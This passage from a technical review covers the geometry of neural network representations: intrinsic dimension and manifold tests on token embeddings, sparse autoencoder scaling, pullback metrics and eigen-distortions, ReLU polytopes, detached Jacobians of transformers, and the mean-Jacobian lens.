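The controls support the explanation. Removing a random tenth of the rows slightly raised the estimates for the affected tables, and the estimate for Gemma-4, whose rows all have the same length, did not change. In Pythia-160M, removing only the shortest 1% lowered the estimate from 27 to 11, and putting back a random quarter of the removed tenth brought it back to 26. A few hundred of the 50,304 rows are therefore enough to produce the whole effect.

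The corrected Pythia estimates still rise from about 10 to 17, although Quemy calls them flat. The estimate for Qwen 3.8-27B is 74 or 34 depending on the correction, and Quemy doesn't explain the difference. GLM-4.7 has 485 near-zero rows that all point in the same direction, so scaling them up turns them into a cluster of near-duplicates. The estimates also depend heavily on the number of rows sampled. With the hub in place, TwoNN gave a median of 161 for random samples of 1,000 Pythia-160M rows, 28 for samples of 16,000, and 14 for the full table.

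### Do the embeddings form a manifold?

A manifold, such as a smooth curve or surface, is a set that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension near each of its points. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, test whether static embeddings fit this description. For each token, they count the other tokens within a radius r and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold, the slope equals the dimension and stays constant up to a radius that depends on the curvature. They reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly, at the 0.001 level.

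They also test the looser fibre bundle hypothesis, which allows extra dimensions at small scales. A narrow strip, for example, is two-dimensional up close but nearly one-dimensional from further away. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
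| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

Without a correction for multiple testing, a threshold of 0.001 would reject about 50 of 50,000 tokens by chance, or 32 of 32,000, which is close to the totals for the manifold test. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, the smallest p-values, such as 3 × 10⁻⁸ for GPT2, would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the few tokens with those values are better evidence than the totals.

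A rejection can mean that the set has a singularity, such as a sharp point, or that it is smooth but curves more strongly than the test assumes, and Robinson and colleagues chose the maximum radius by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. A failure to reject is uninformative, so the test cannot show that the remaining tokens lie on a manifold.

Their other argument is that the local dimension varies too much for a single manifold. In GPT-2, the small-radius estimates of dimension had a median of 389, with half of the tokens between 20 and 531. Quemy ran their released test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens and found that the hub caused most of this spread. Removing the short rows lowered the median from 507 to 41 and left no token above 300. But the number of formal rejections fell only from three to two, so the hub does not explain them.

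Robinson and colleagues also argue that surrounding text does not reliably remove irregularities. They prove that, for almost all transformers, the irregularities persist into the output if the number of output tokens m satisfies

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w,

where w is the length of the context window, ℓ is the width of the embeddings and d is the dimension of a manifold that contains all the embeddings. With the small-radius median of 389, GPT2 would need 1,038 output tokens, more than its window of 1,024, so the condition fails. With the larger-radius median of 14, it would need only 38. A median is a doubtful choice for d, however, because half of the tokens have a higher local dimension. The theorem also concerns the output as a whole, and gives no estimate of the dimension of a hidden layer.

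Data can have low local dimension without lying on a manifold. For example, two crossing lines are not a manifold at the point where they meet, but two directions are enough to describe the data near that point, and one is enough everywhere else. A smooth manifold can also have many dimensions, as 4,096-dimensional space does. Local PCA needs only that most of the variance in a region lies along a few directions. Methods that assume a unique tangent at every point, or measure distances along a curved surface, also need smoothness.

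### Contextual activations

An analyst of contextual activations must first decide which vectors to compare. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that only the last position in a left-to-right model can contain information about the whole text, so many studies use one vector per text. *Less is More* uses vectors from all positions, which mixes texts and words of every kind.

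*Less is More* takes 60,000 activations from the last layer, finds the 128 nearest neighbours of each, and uses TwoNN to estimate the dimension of each neighbourhood. On the MultiWOZ collection of task-oriented dialogues, the median estimate for RoBERTa-base, whose activations have 768 dimensions, was about 7, and half of the estimates were between about 5.5 and 8. The paper interprets this spread as a sign that the activations occupy several regions of different dimension. Some of the spread must be estimation error, because 128 independent distance ratios would give a standard error of about 9%.

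Other studies use different models and estimate one dimension per layer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak TwoNN values of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a range of about 5 to 38 for widths from 768 to 4,096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses the last token of each of 50,000 100-word passages, in five batches of 10,000. In each of its models, the estimate was orders of magnitude below the width of over 3,500 and peaked in the middle layers.

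In all these results, the dimension is a small fraction of the width, but the exact values are less certain. The estimators underestimate dimensions above about 15, and *Less is More* warns against comparing its absolute values between architectures. Quemy did not follow the hub into later layers, so its effect on contextual estimates is unknown.

Neighbourhoods are wide even in seven dimensions. If 60,000 points filled a seven-dimensional ball evenly, the 128 points nearest the centre would extend to 42% of the ball's radius. In 20 dimensions, they would extend to 74%. So a neighbourhood with enough samples may still be too wide to be nearly flat.

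### Changes during training

*Less is More* makes a stronger case for changes in dimension than for absolute values, because the model architecture and sampling method stay fixed in each comparison. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on 10,000 MultiWOZ examples clearly lowered the local dimension on held-out MultiWOZ dialogues. The standardised difference (the change in the mean divided by the spread) was 1.19 there, but only about 0.1 on Wikipedia and Reddit text. GPT-2-medium showed a similar drop on its fine-tuning data. The estimate therefore depends on the set of inputs as well as the model.

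In another experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained on addition modulo 197. The runs that generalised did so long after they had memorised the training examples, a delay known as grokking. In these runs, the mean local dimension on the training data began to fall as accuracy on unseen examples began to rise. In the runs that trained on only 10% or 15% of the examples and did not generalise in the period shown, the mean local dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat.

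A falling dimension can also precede overfitting. When the researchers trained a BERT model to recognise emotions in dialogue, the mean dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch and then rose to about 8, while validation loss increased. Part of the accuracy score for rare emotions improved over the same period, so the model did not get worse in every respect as the dimension rose. These results are correlations in a few small models, and the experiments did not change the dimension directly to test whether generalisation would change as well.

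### The cost of curved features for a global dictionary

Low-dimensional but curved activations can be expensive for a sparse autoencoder, because it may spend many dictionary entries on one curve. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of allocating N entries among features. They assume that each entry serves a single feature and that different features occupy subspaces at right angles. If feature i is present in a fraction p_i of inputs and receives n_i entries, the expected loss is

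sum over i of p_i L(n_i).

Let the frequencies fall as p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)), where i is the feature's rank, and the loss on each feature as L(n) = n^(−β). A small β means that extra entries keep improving the reconstruction of a feature, but only slowly. At the optimum, one more entry must reduce the expected loss equally for every feature, so

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)).

If α is less than β, the number of features found, meaning those with at least one entry, grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, most new entries go to common features, and the number found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved and the rest were simple on-off features, an SAE with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

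The number of entries an SAE uses for a curved feature depends on the feature's shape. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres and measured β at about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. The loss kept falling as the SAEs grew to at least 10,000 entries. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in intensity, the loss levelled off after about 2d entries, where d is the number of dimensions the feature spans. The SAE used two entries per axis, one for each direction, because its entries cannot be negative. Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity more realistic, which makes the extreme waste seen with hollow spheres less likely in practice.

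By this rule, the toy circle with varying intensity would need about 40 entries, although its intrinsic dimension would be only 2. A low intrinsic dimension therefore does not imply that a global dictionary needs few entries.

Measurements on real SAEs have not settled whether β is less than α. In two SAEs for Gemma models, the frequency of entries fell with rank at exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and Michaud and colleagues infer from this that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative and favour the harmless case. Entries that tile a curve should also have near neighbours with almost the same direction, but few entries in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B did. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 entries with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE the researchers examined further, those neighbours never became active.

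Tiling can also occur on a smaller scale, as in the mixed solutions that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. In their synthetic test, with known curved sets in 128 dimensions, SAEs were best at representing each set with a compact group of directions when about four entries were active at a time. They did worse with fewer or more, so how compactly an SAE represents a curved feature depends on its sparsity setting as well as on the feature's shape.

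## What does the derivative of a representation show at a single input?

The Jacobian J(x) can be computed from a single input and the network's weights, whereas estimating the dimension of a neighbourhood takes thousands of activations. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian describes exactly how the representation changes throughout a region of inputs around x. Transformers have no such regions, and one method for analysing them replaces the true Jacobian with a different matrix.

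### The pullback metric

A small change e to the input moves the representation by about J(x)e. The squared length of that movement is

‖J(x)e‖² = eᵀG(x)e, where G(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x).

The matrix G(x) is called the pullback metric because it pulls distances in activation space back to input space. It has one row and one column for each input coordinate, however wide the layer is, so analysts can use it to compare layers of different widths. Rotating activation space by a matrix Q turns J into QJ but leaves G unchanged, because QᵀQ is the identity.

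For the toy circle, the input is a single angle, so G is a single number, the squared length of the tangent. When m = 10, G is 38.5.

With several input coordinates, the movement also depends on the direction of the step. G is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. A step of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ moves the representation by about ε√λ. A small step of fixed length therefore moves the representation most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and least along the one with the smallest.

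These directions can differ sharply between inputs, even in a layer with two inputs and two ReLU units:

h(x) = (ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂)).

At x = (2, 1), the units receive totals of 3 and 1, so both are active. The Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and G is twice the identity matrix. A small step in any direction in the input therefore moves the representation √2 times the length of that step.

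At x = (1, 2), the totals are 3 and −1, so the second unit is off and the second row of the Jacobian is zero. Every entry of G is 1, and its eigenvalues are 2, along (1, 1), and 0, along (1, −1). A step from (1, 2) to (1.2, 1.8) leaves the representation at (3, 0), so no later layer can recover the difference between the two inputs.

The eigenvectors also depend on the input's units. Halving the unit for x₁ would double its values, and the layer at (2, 1) would then appear only half as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Pixels share a natural unit, unlike measurements such as a patient's age and weight.

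### Fisher information

The pullback metric weights every direction of activation space equally, whereas the Fisher information matrix gives less weight to noisier directions. The Fisher information matrix measures how well an ideal observer could tell neighbouring inputs apart given a noisy copy of the representation.

Suppose that the observer receives r = f(x) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. The log-likelihood of r is

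log p(r | x) = −½ (r − f(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − f(x)) + constant,

and its gradient with respect to x is

s = JᵀΣ⁻¹(r − f(x)).

The Fisher information F is the average of ssᵀ over the noise. The average of (r − f(x))(r − f(x))ᵀ is Σ, so

F = JᵀΣ⁻¹ Σ Σ⁻¹J = JᵀΣ⁻¹J.

If the noise is independent with variance 1 in every coordinate, Σ is the identity and F equals the pullback metric. With other noise, F can differ from the pullback metric. For example, suppose the noise in the two-unit layer at (2, 1) has variance 1 in the first unit and 4 in the second. The eigenvalues of F are then 2 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1), so a change along (1, −1) must be twice as large as one along (1, 1) to be equally detectable.

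Most artificial networks are deterministic, so the analyst has to choose Σ. In *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) assume independent noise of equal variance, which makes F the pullback metric. This assumption is simple, but it isn't based on any property of the network.

### Testing the eigenvectors on people

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) uses these eigenvectors to compare networks with human vision. The eigen-distortions of a photograph are the eigenvectors of F with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The model predicts that these are the most and least noticeable changes to the photograph.

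The matrix F is too large to store, with about 2.5 billion entries for a 224 by 224 image. But multiplying F by a single image takes little computation, and doing so repeatedly finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The researchers started from random noise, multiplied it by F, rescaled the result to length 1, and repeated. Each multiplication scales the component along every eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. To find the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, they did the same with F − λ_max I, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue and I is the identity. Subtracting λ_max moves the largest eigenvalue to zero and leaves the smallest one furthest from zero.

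An observer who relies on the noisy representation can detect a distortion along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ only if the distortion's size is at least β/√λ, where β depends on the noise. If human thresholds are proportional to this bound, the threshold for the least noticeable distortion should be √(λ_max/λ_min) times the threshold for the most noticeable one. Berardino and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the ratio of the thresholds measured in people. A high score means people easily see the changes that move the representation most and hardly see those that move it least.

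In each trial, a participant saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. The strength of the distortion varied over 120 trials, and the threshold was the strength at which the participant chose correctly 75% of the time. The experiment used six photographs.

Ten people took this test with distortions from six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. Early layers matched human sensitivity better than deep ones. The distortions that changed a layer's representation most were easier to see for deeper layers than for early ones, but so, in general, were the distortions that changed it least. The deep layers therefore barely responded to some changes that people noticed. Berardino and colleagues suggest that training or the architecture may have made these layers insensitive to too many changes. The last layer they tested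 has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so its smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero. Many directions share this eigenvalue, and the random start determines which of them the procedure returns as the least noticeable change.

In a second experiment, they trained several models to predict human ratings of distorted images. The models predicted held-out ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.86 for a four-layer convolutional network with 436,908 parameters, 0.84 for a reweighted VGG16, and 0.82 for a 12-parameter model of early visual processing. In the eigen-distortion test with 19 people, the 12-parameter model did substantially better than the other two, which did slightly worse than the early layers of the original VGG16. Fitting a large collection of ratings well had left the models' local sensitivities mostly unconstrained.

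The test compares a model with people, so it doesn't show whether the derivative is a useful description of the network itself. The eigenvectors also describe the network's response to very small changes, while people can only see a distortion above some minimum size, at which that response may no longer be linear. And the test uses only two eigenvectors per image, so it can't separate models that differ only in the others. Feather and colleagues address part of this problem with principal distortions, a pair of image changes that best separates a set of models.

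### Linear regions

In the two-unit layer, the derivative at (1, 2) gives a linear approximation that is exact along the direction (1, −1) until the second unit switches on at (1.5, 1.5), about 0.71 away. The representation stays at (3, 0) up to that point. At (1.6, 1.4), it is (3, 0.2).

The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂ divide the input plane into four regions, and the layer computes a different linear function on each:

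| Region | Active units | Representation | Changes that move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > \|x₂\| | both | (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) | all |
| x₂ > \|x₁\| | first | (x₁ + x₂, 0) | any with a component along (1, 1) |
| x₂ < −\|x₁\| | second | (0, x₁ − x₂) | any with a component along (1, −1) |
| x₁ < −\|x₂\| | neither | (0, 0) | none |

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that deeper ReLU networks divide their inputs in the same way. When the on-off state of every unit is fixed, each ReLU multiplies its total input by 1 or 0, so the layers combine into a single affine function, Ŵx + b̂. Each unit's total input is also affine in x, so requiring the unit to be on or off imposes a linear inequality on x. Together, these inequalities define a convex region with flat sides, called a polytope. The Jacobian is Ŵ everywhere inside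 it.

Chu and colleagues turned this proof into a method called OpenBox. For each training example, it records the pattern of active units. If the pattern is new, it stores the matrix Ŵ, the offset b̂ and the inequalities that bound the region. For a classifier, each row of Ŵ holds the weights the network gives to every input coordinate when it scores one class. The inequalities show why the example belongs to that region.

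One test of OpenBox used small networks that classified 28 by 28 images of clothing. Ten hidden units allow 1,024 patterns of active and inactive units, but 8,000 training images of ankle boots and bags produced only 78, and 8,000 images of coats and pullovers produced 23. OpenBox's predictions matched the network's exactly on 600 test images for each task. LIME's predictions differed considerably from the network's on the coats and pullovers and sometimes fell outside the range 0 to 1. OpenBox has one advantage in this comparison because it reads the network's weights, while LIME needs only the network's outputs.

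Exact explanations were sometimes hard to read. On images of coats and pullovers, the network's local weights captured finer detail than the weights of ordinary logistic regression, but they were more cluttered. The network classified 86.8% of test images correctly, compared with 83.9% for logistic regression. Training the network with sparse, non-negative weights made its local weights much easier to read, with an accuracy of 86.7%.

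For about half of the test images, OpenBox gave exactly the same weights to the image and its nearest neighbour, as happens when both lie in the same region. Many of the other pairs fell into different regions, even though the network had only ten hidden units. A network with thousands of units has far more boundaries between regions, so two natural images will rarely share one, and each will need its own explanation.

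### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) respond to this problem by grouping regions of activation space. They record which units are on in a starting layer and the layers after it, as a string of zeros and ones called a spline code. Each code labels one polytope in the starting layer's activation space.

Two polytopes that share a side differ in the state of one unit, so the network usually transforms activations in both polytopes in similar ways. The Hamming distance between two codes, which is the number of entries where they differ, therefore roughly measures how differently the network treats two activations. Black and colleagues propose that a feature corresponds to a group of nearby polytopes, which an analyst can find by clustering the codes.

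The researchers' motivation is that a single neuron or direction often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A direction's effect can also change with scale. When the researchers multiplied the hidden activations for an image of a cougar by a large enough factor, the network classified the image as a cheetah, even though their direction stayed the same. If directions keep their meanings only within certain regions, the boundaries might mark where those meanings stop applying.

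Black and colleagues tested three predictions. The first was that regions have single meanings even where directions do not. They clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, and found that most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. Clustering the spline codes gave similar results. One cluster contained "http" and "https", and another contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

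This supports the idea that nearby activations have similar meanings, but it is weaker evidence about polytopes. Clustering the raw activations uses no information about boundaries, and the researchers expect any method that groups nearby activations to find such clusters. Each entry in a code records which side of a boundary an activation is on, so the code also contains much of the information about where the activation lies. The researchers used another method to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2 Small, and most of those directions appeared to have single meanings too.

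GPT-2 is also an imperfect test of the theory because its units use GELU, a smooth function with no sharp switch between on and off. Its spline codes come from applying a threshold, and they do not mark regions where the network is exactly affine.

The second prediction was that boundaries are denser between images of different classes. To test this, the researchers divided the Hamming distance between two codes by the ordinary distance between the activations. In InceptionV1, this ratio was higher for pairs from different classes than for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance. It grew in layers closer to the output and did not appear in an untrained network.

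The third prediction, that the predicted class changes where boundaries are dense, was only partly correct. When the researchers scaled an activation down, they found a dense shell of boundaries between it and the origin. When they scaled it up, the boundaries became less dense, but the predicted class still changed.

This mixed result suggests a weakness in counting boundaries, because crossing one may change the network's function a lot, a little or not at all. Consider a network with one hidden layer, y = V ReLU(Wx + b). Its Jacobian is

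J = sum over active units j of v_j w_jᵀ,

where w_j holds the unit's incoming weights and v_j its outgoing weights. Crossing the boundary of unit j adds or removes one term, of size ‖v_j‖‖w_j‖. A unit with outgoing weights 100 times as large changes the Jacobian 100 times as much, but the Hamming distance counts both units equally. A boundary can even have no effect. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, although both of its units switch at zero. Black and colleagues make the assumption explicit when they say that neighbouring polytopes act similarly as long as no neuron has unusually large weights.

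The other difficulty is the number of regions. One layer of 1,000 ReLU units can divide a plane into as many as 500,501 regions, and a space of 1,000 dimensions into 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Real networks have fewer than the maximum, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of units, and almost all regions will contain no data. Clustering codes makes the number manageable, but the description is no longer exact because the polytopes in a cluster don't share one affine function. Black and colleagues say they are not sure the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They also concede that polytopes do not yet break a representation down into parts that can be understood separately, as a dictionary of directions is meant to do.

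### Freezing a transformer at one input

A transformer's attention weights, which determine how much information each token position receives from the others, change smoothly with the input. The normalisation steps, which rescale each vector, and the gates in many modern models, which multiply one function of the input by another, also change smoothly. Transformers therefore have no linear regions to enumerate. The true Jacobian still exists at every input, but multiplying it by the input does not reproduce the output.

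In the two-unit ReLU layer, multiplying the Jacobian at an input by that input gives the layer's output, which is (3, 1) at (2, 1) and (3, 0) at (1, 2). The same holds for any ReLU network without offsets, because doubling the input doubles the output.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, obtains a similar identity for transformers by freezing their nonlinear parts. The method relies on the fact that each operation in many open models has the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. For one prompt x*, the procedure holds every such factor at the value A(x*) and lets only the remaining x vary:

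- In a normalisation step, x divided by its own scale, the scale becomes a constant.
- In attention, the output is a weighted sum of linear functions of the tokens' vectors, and the weights become constants.
- In a gated layer, the gate becomes a constant and the linear function that it multiplies remains.

What is left is linear in x. Differentiating it gives the "detached Jacobian" J⁺, named after the software instruction that tells a program to treat a quantity as a constant. If the model has no added offsets, then

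y = sum over input tokens i of J⁺_i(x*) x*_i,

where y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. There is one matrix for each input token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each has 3,072 rows and columns.

The detached Jacobian differs from the model's derivative because it holds some input-dependent terms fixed. The function Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), which some language models use, shows the difference. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88, the function's value is 1.76 and its true derivative is 1.09. Holding the sigmoid fixed gives a slope of 0.88, and multiplying this slope by the input reproduces the value exactly, while the true derivative would give 2.18. But if x rises to 2.1, the function rises by 0.109. The true derivative predicts this rise almost perfectly, and the frozen slope predicts 0.088, about a fifth too little.

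In a normalisation step, the true derivative and the frozen version differ along the direction of the input vector. Doubling the input also doubles the scale it is divided by, so the output stays the same and the true derivative in that direction is zero. The frozen version treats the scale as fixed, so doubling the input doubles its output.

### What the frozen matrices contain

The reconstruction is accurate to the limits of the computer's arithmetic. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised account of the method, Golden reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The earlier paper reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision, and included a compressed 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise,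 as expected if the identity is exact. This confirms that the implementation is correct, but it doesn't show that the matrices describe how the model works.

Golden analyses these matrices with the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a set of input directions, each paired with an output direction and a strength, called a singular value. He summarises the singular values with the stable rank, which is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. A stable rank of 1 means that only one pair of directions has a nonzero strength. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first input token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

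The directions can be translated into words by finding the tokens with the most similar vectors. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The strongest output directions corresponded to "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, which predicted "only", recognisable concepts appeared by layer 25. Later layers added words such as "coast", "span" and "deck", but also "Saddam" and "Elvis".

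Many matrices turn the same input into the same output, so the evidence for Golden's conclusion that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces is weaker than it looks. For a prompt of one token with vector x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² also reproduces the output exactly. It has rank 1 regardless of the model, and its only output direction is y. So an exact reconstruction and a low rank don't show that a matrix is the right one, and we should partly expect to find the predicted word among the strongest output directions. The freezing procedure also involves choices, so it doesn't determine a single matrix either. In a gated layer that multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx, one could freeze Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish and keep Wx, which would give a different matrix with the same output.

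A pilot steering experiment tests this more directly. Golden computed the frozen matrix at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the vectors of a new prompt and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also mentioned the bridge in unrelated sentences. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. However, a matrix with a stable rank near 1 turns most inputs into multiples of one vector. To the extent that the intermediate matrices have this property, the method may work much like adding an ordinary steering vector.

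According to Golden, the matrix is accurate only at the exact input for which it was computed, and would be extremely different a short distance away. The revised paper therefore calls the models "pointwise" linear, while the first version called them locally linear. Golden considers this less of a problem for language than it might seem, since real prompts are isolated points in the space of embeddings. His argument supports using the matrix to explain a single output, but not to predict what would happen if one word of the prompt changed, because the new prompt has its own matrix.

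Each prompt therefore needs its own Jacobian, which takes about 10 seconds to compute for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B. An approximate method finds the 16 strongest directions for prompts of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B. To draw conclusions about a model as a whole, researchers must either compare many Jacobians or use a summary such as the mean Jacobian, which averages the true derivatives over many inputs.

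*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which freeze similar terms. For one prompt, they hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their observed values. They replace the layers that contain the gates with a trained dictionary of sparse features, rather than freezing the gates, and add a fixed correction for whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. The total input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the corrections, which the graph shows as links. The features have the same labels in every prompt, which makes the graphs easier to compare than Golden's matrices, but each graph's links hold only for its own prompt. Because the attention weights are constants, the graph can show what information moved between two positions but not why the model attended to one from the other.

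## Should derivatives from many inputs be averaged into one map?

The mean Jacobian averages the Jacobians of many prompts into one matrix that can be applied to any input, so it is a global description built from local ones. In an early version, Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over a handful of examples of a single relation, such as "plays the instrument", and the resulting map took "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, averages over general text instead. It lists the words that an activation in the middle of a language model tends to make the model say, now or later.

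### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, construct the lens for a layer ℓ as follows:

1. Run a prompt through the model and take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token position t.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the final residual stream, at the same position or a later one t′, with respect to h. This matrix has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions.
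3. Average these matrices over all source positions t, all target positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The result is the mean Jacobian J_ℓ.
4. Multiply J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix W_U, which converts the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ that corresponds to one token.

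To read an activation h, the analyst computes

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation step, and looks at the tokens with the highest scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took the derivative of the second-to-last layer's output, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

They average over many prompts because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how that prompt uses the concept. In a question about the colours of planets, for example, a push towards "Mars" might mainly raise the score of "red". Averaging should largely cancel such effects on particular answers and preserve the effect on the word "Mars".

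Gurnee and colleagues compared their Jacobian lens with two older lenses. The logit lens replaces J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. The tuned lens fits an affine map at each layer to predict the model's final output. The test used six kinds of prompt in which the model had to work out a known intermediate word that was not in the prompt and was not the predicted output. The Jacobian lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did on all six, although its advantage over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and word associations. In one example with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively deeper layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but it gave meaningless word fragments in the first 58% of the layers.

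On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word also changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions for that word. However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

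*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, gives a small example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens ranked "spider" among the top eight words only after layer 26.

Swapping one concept for another tests whether the same directions work in different prompts. The experimenter measures an activation's coordinates along two tokens' directions, then exchanges the two coordinates and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Replacing "France" with "China" changed a model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across the full set of tests, though, *J-Space* reports that the swap produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. The average directions are therefore useful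 in varied contexts but unreliable.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how much averaging is necessary by fitting the lens on between 1 and 1,000 prompts. It outperformed both older lenses with as few as 10 prompts, and more prompts brought modest gains. Even the one-prompt version averages over positions, and the researchers applied it to other prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the mean Jacobian compares with the Jacobian of the prompt an analyst wants to understand.

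### What an average keeps and discards

Let J_c be the Jacobian in context c, and let J̄ be the mean over contexts. For any fixed matrix M,

average of ‖J_c − M‖² = average of ‖J_c − J̄‖² + ‖J̄ − M‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The last term is zero only when M = J̄, so the mean is the best single stand-in for all the Jacobians in squared error. The other term on the right is their variance, V, which no fixed matrix can remove. Setting M to zero gives

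average of ‖J_c‖² = ‖J̄‖² + V.

The mean therefore keeps a share ‖J̄‖² / (‖J̄‖² + V) of the Jacobians' average squared size.

Suppose that a model has two equally common contexts, with Jacobians

J_A = (1, 0; 0, 1) and J_B = (1, 0; 0, −1),

where the semicolon separates rows. A push along the first direction has the same effect in both contexts, while a push along the second has opposite effects. The mean is (1, 0; 0, 0), which keeps half of the squared size. It suggests that the second direction does nothing, although that direction has as large an effect as the first in every context. The toy circle is a more extreme case, since its tangents average to zero.

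Averaging the pullback metrics instead avoids this cancellation. In both contexts, JᵀJ is the identity, so its average correctly shows that the representation is equally sensitive to both directions, but not which way the representation moves. *JLD* (2026) uses a related average to measure perceptual distance between images. It multiplies each gradient by its own transpose so that the sign doesn't matter, averages the results over 100 images, and keeps the 64 strongest directions. Across 153 image perturbations, an early layer's change along these directions predicted the ranking of changes in the network's output far better than the layer's whole change did.

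The decomposition also explains why a lens can settle after a few prompts even if individual Jacobians differ greatly. The average of n independent Jacobians estimates J̄ with an expected squared error of V/n. If V is nine times ‖J̄‖², then averaging 100 Jacobians reduces the error to 9% of ‖J̄‖², even though the squared size of J̄ is only 10% of the Jacobians' average squared size. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that the lens settled quickly in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. The similarities between different layers' token directions showed a broad split between early and late layers with one fitting prompt, and looked much the same with 100 prompts as with 1,000. This is evidence that the mean is easy to estimate, but it gives little information about how similar the Jacobians are across prompts.

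### Mean derivatives and fitted lines

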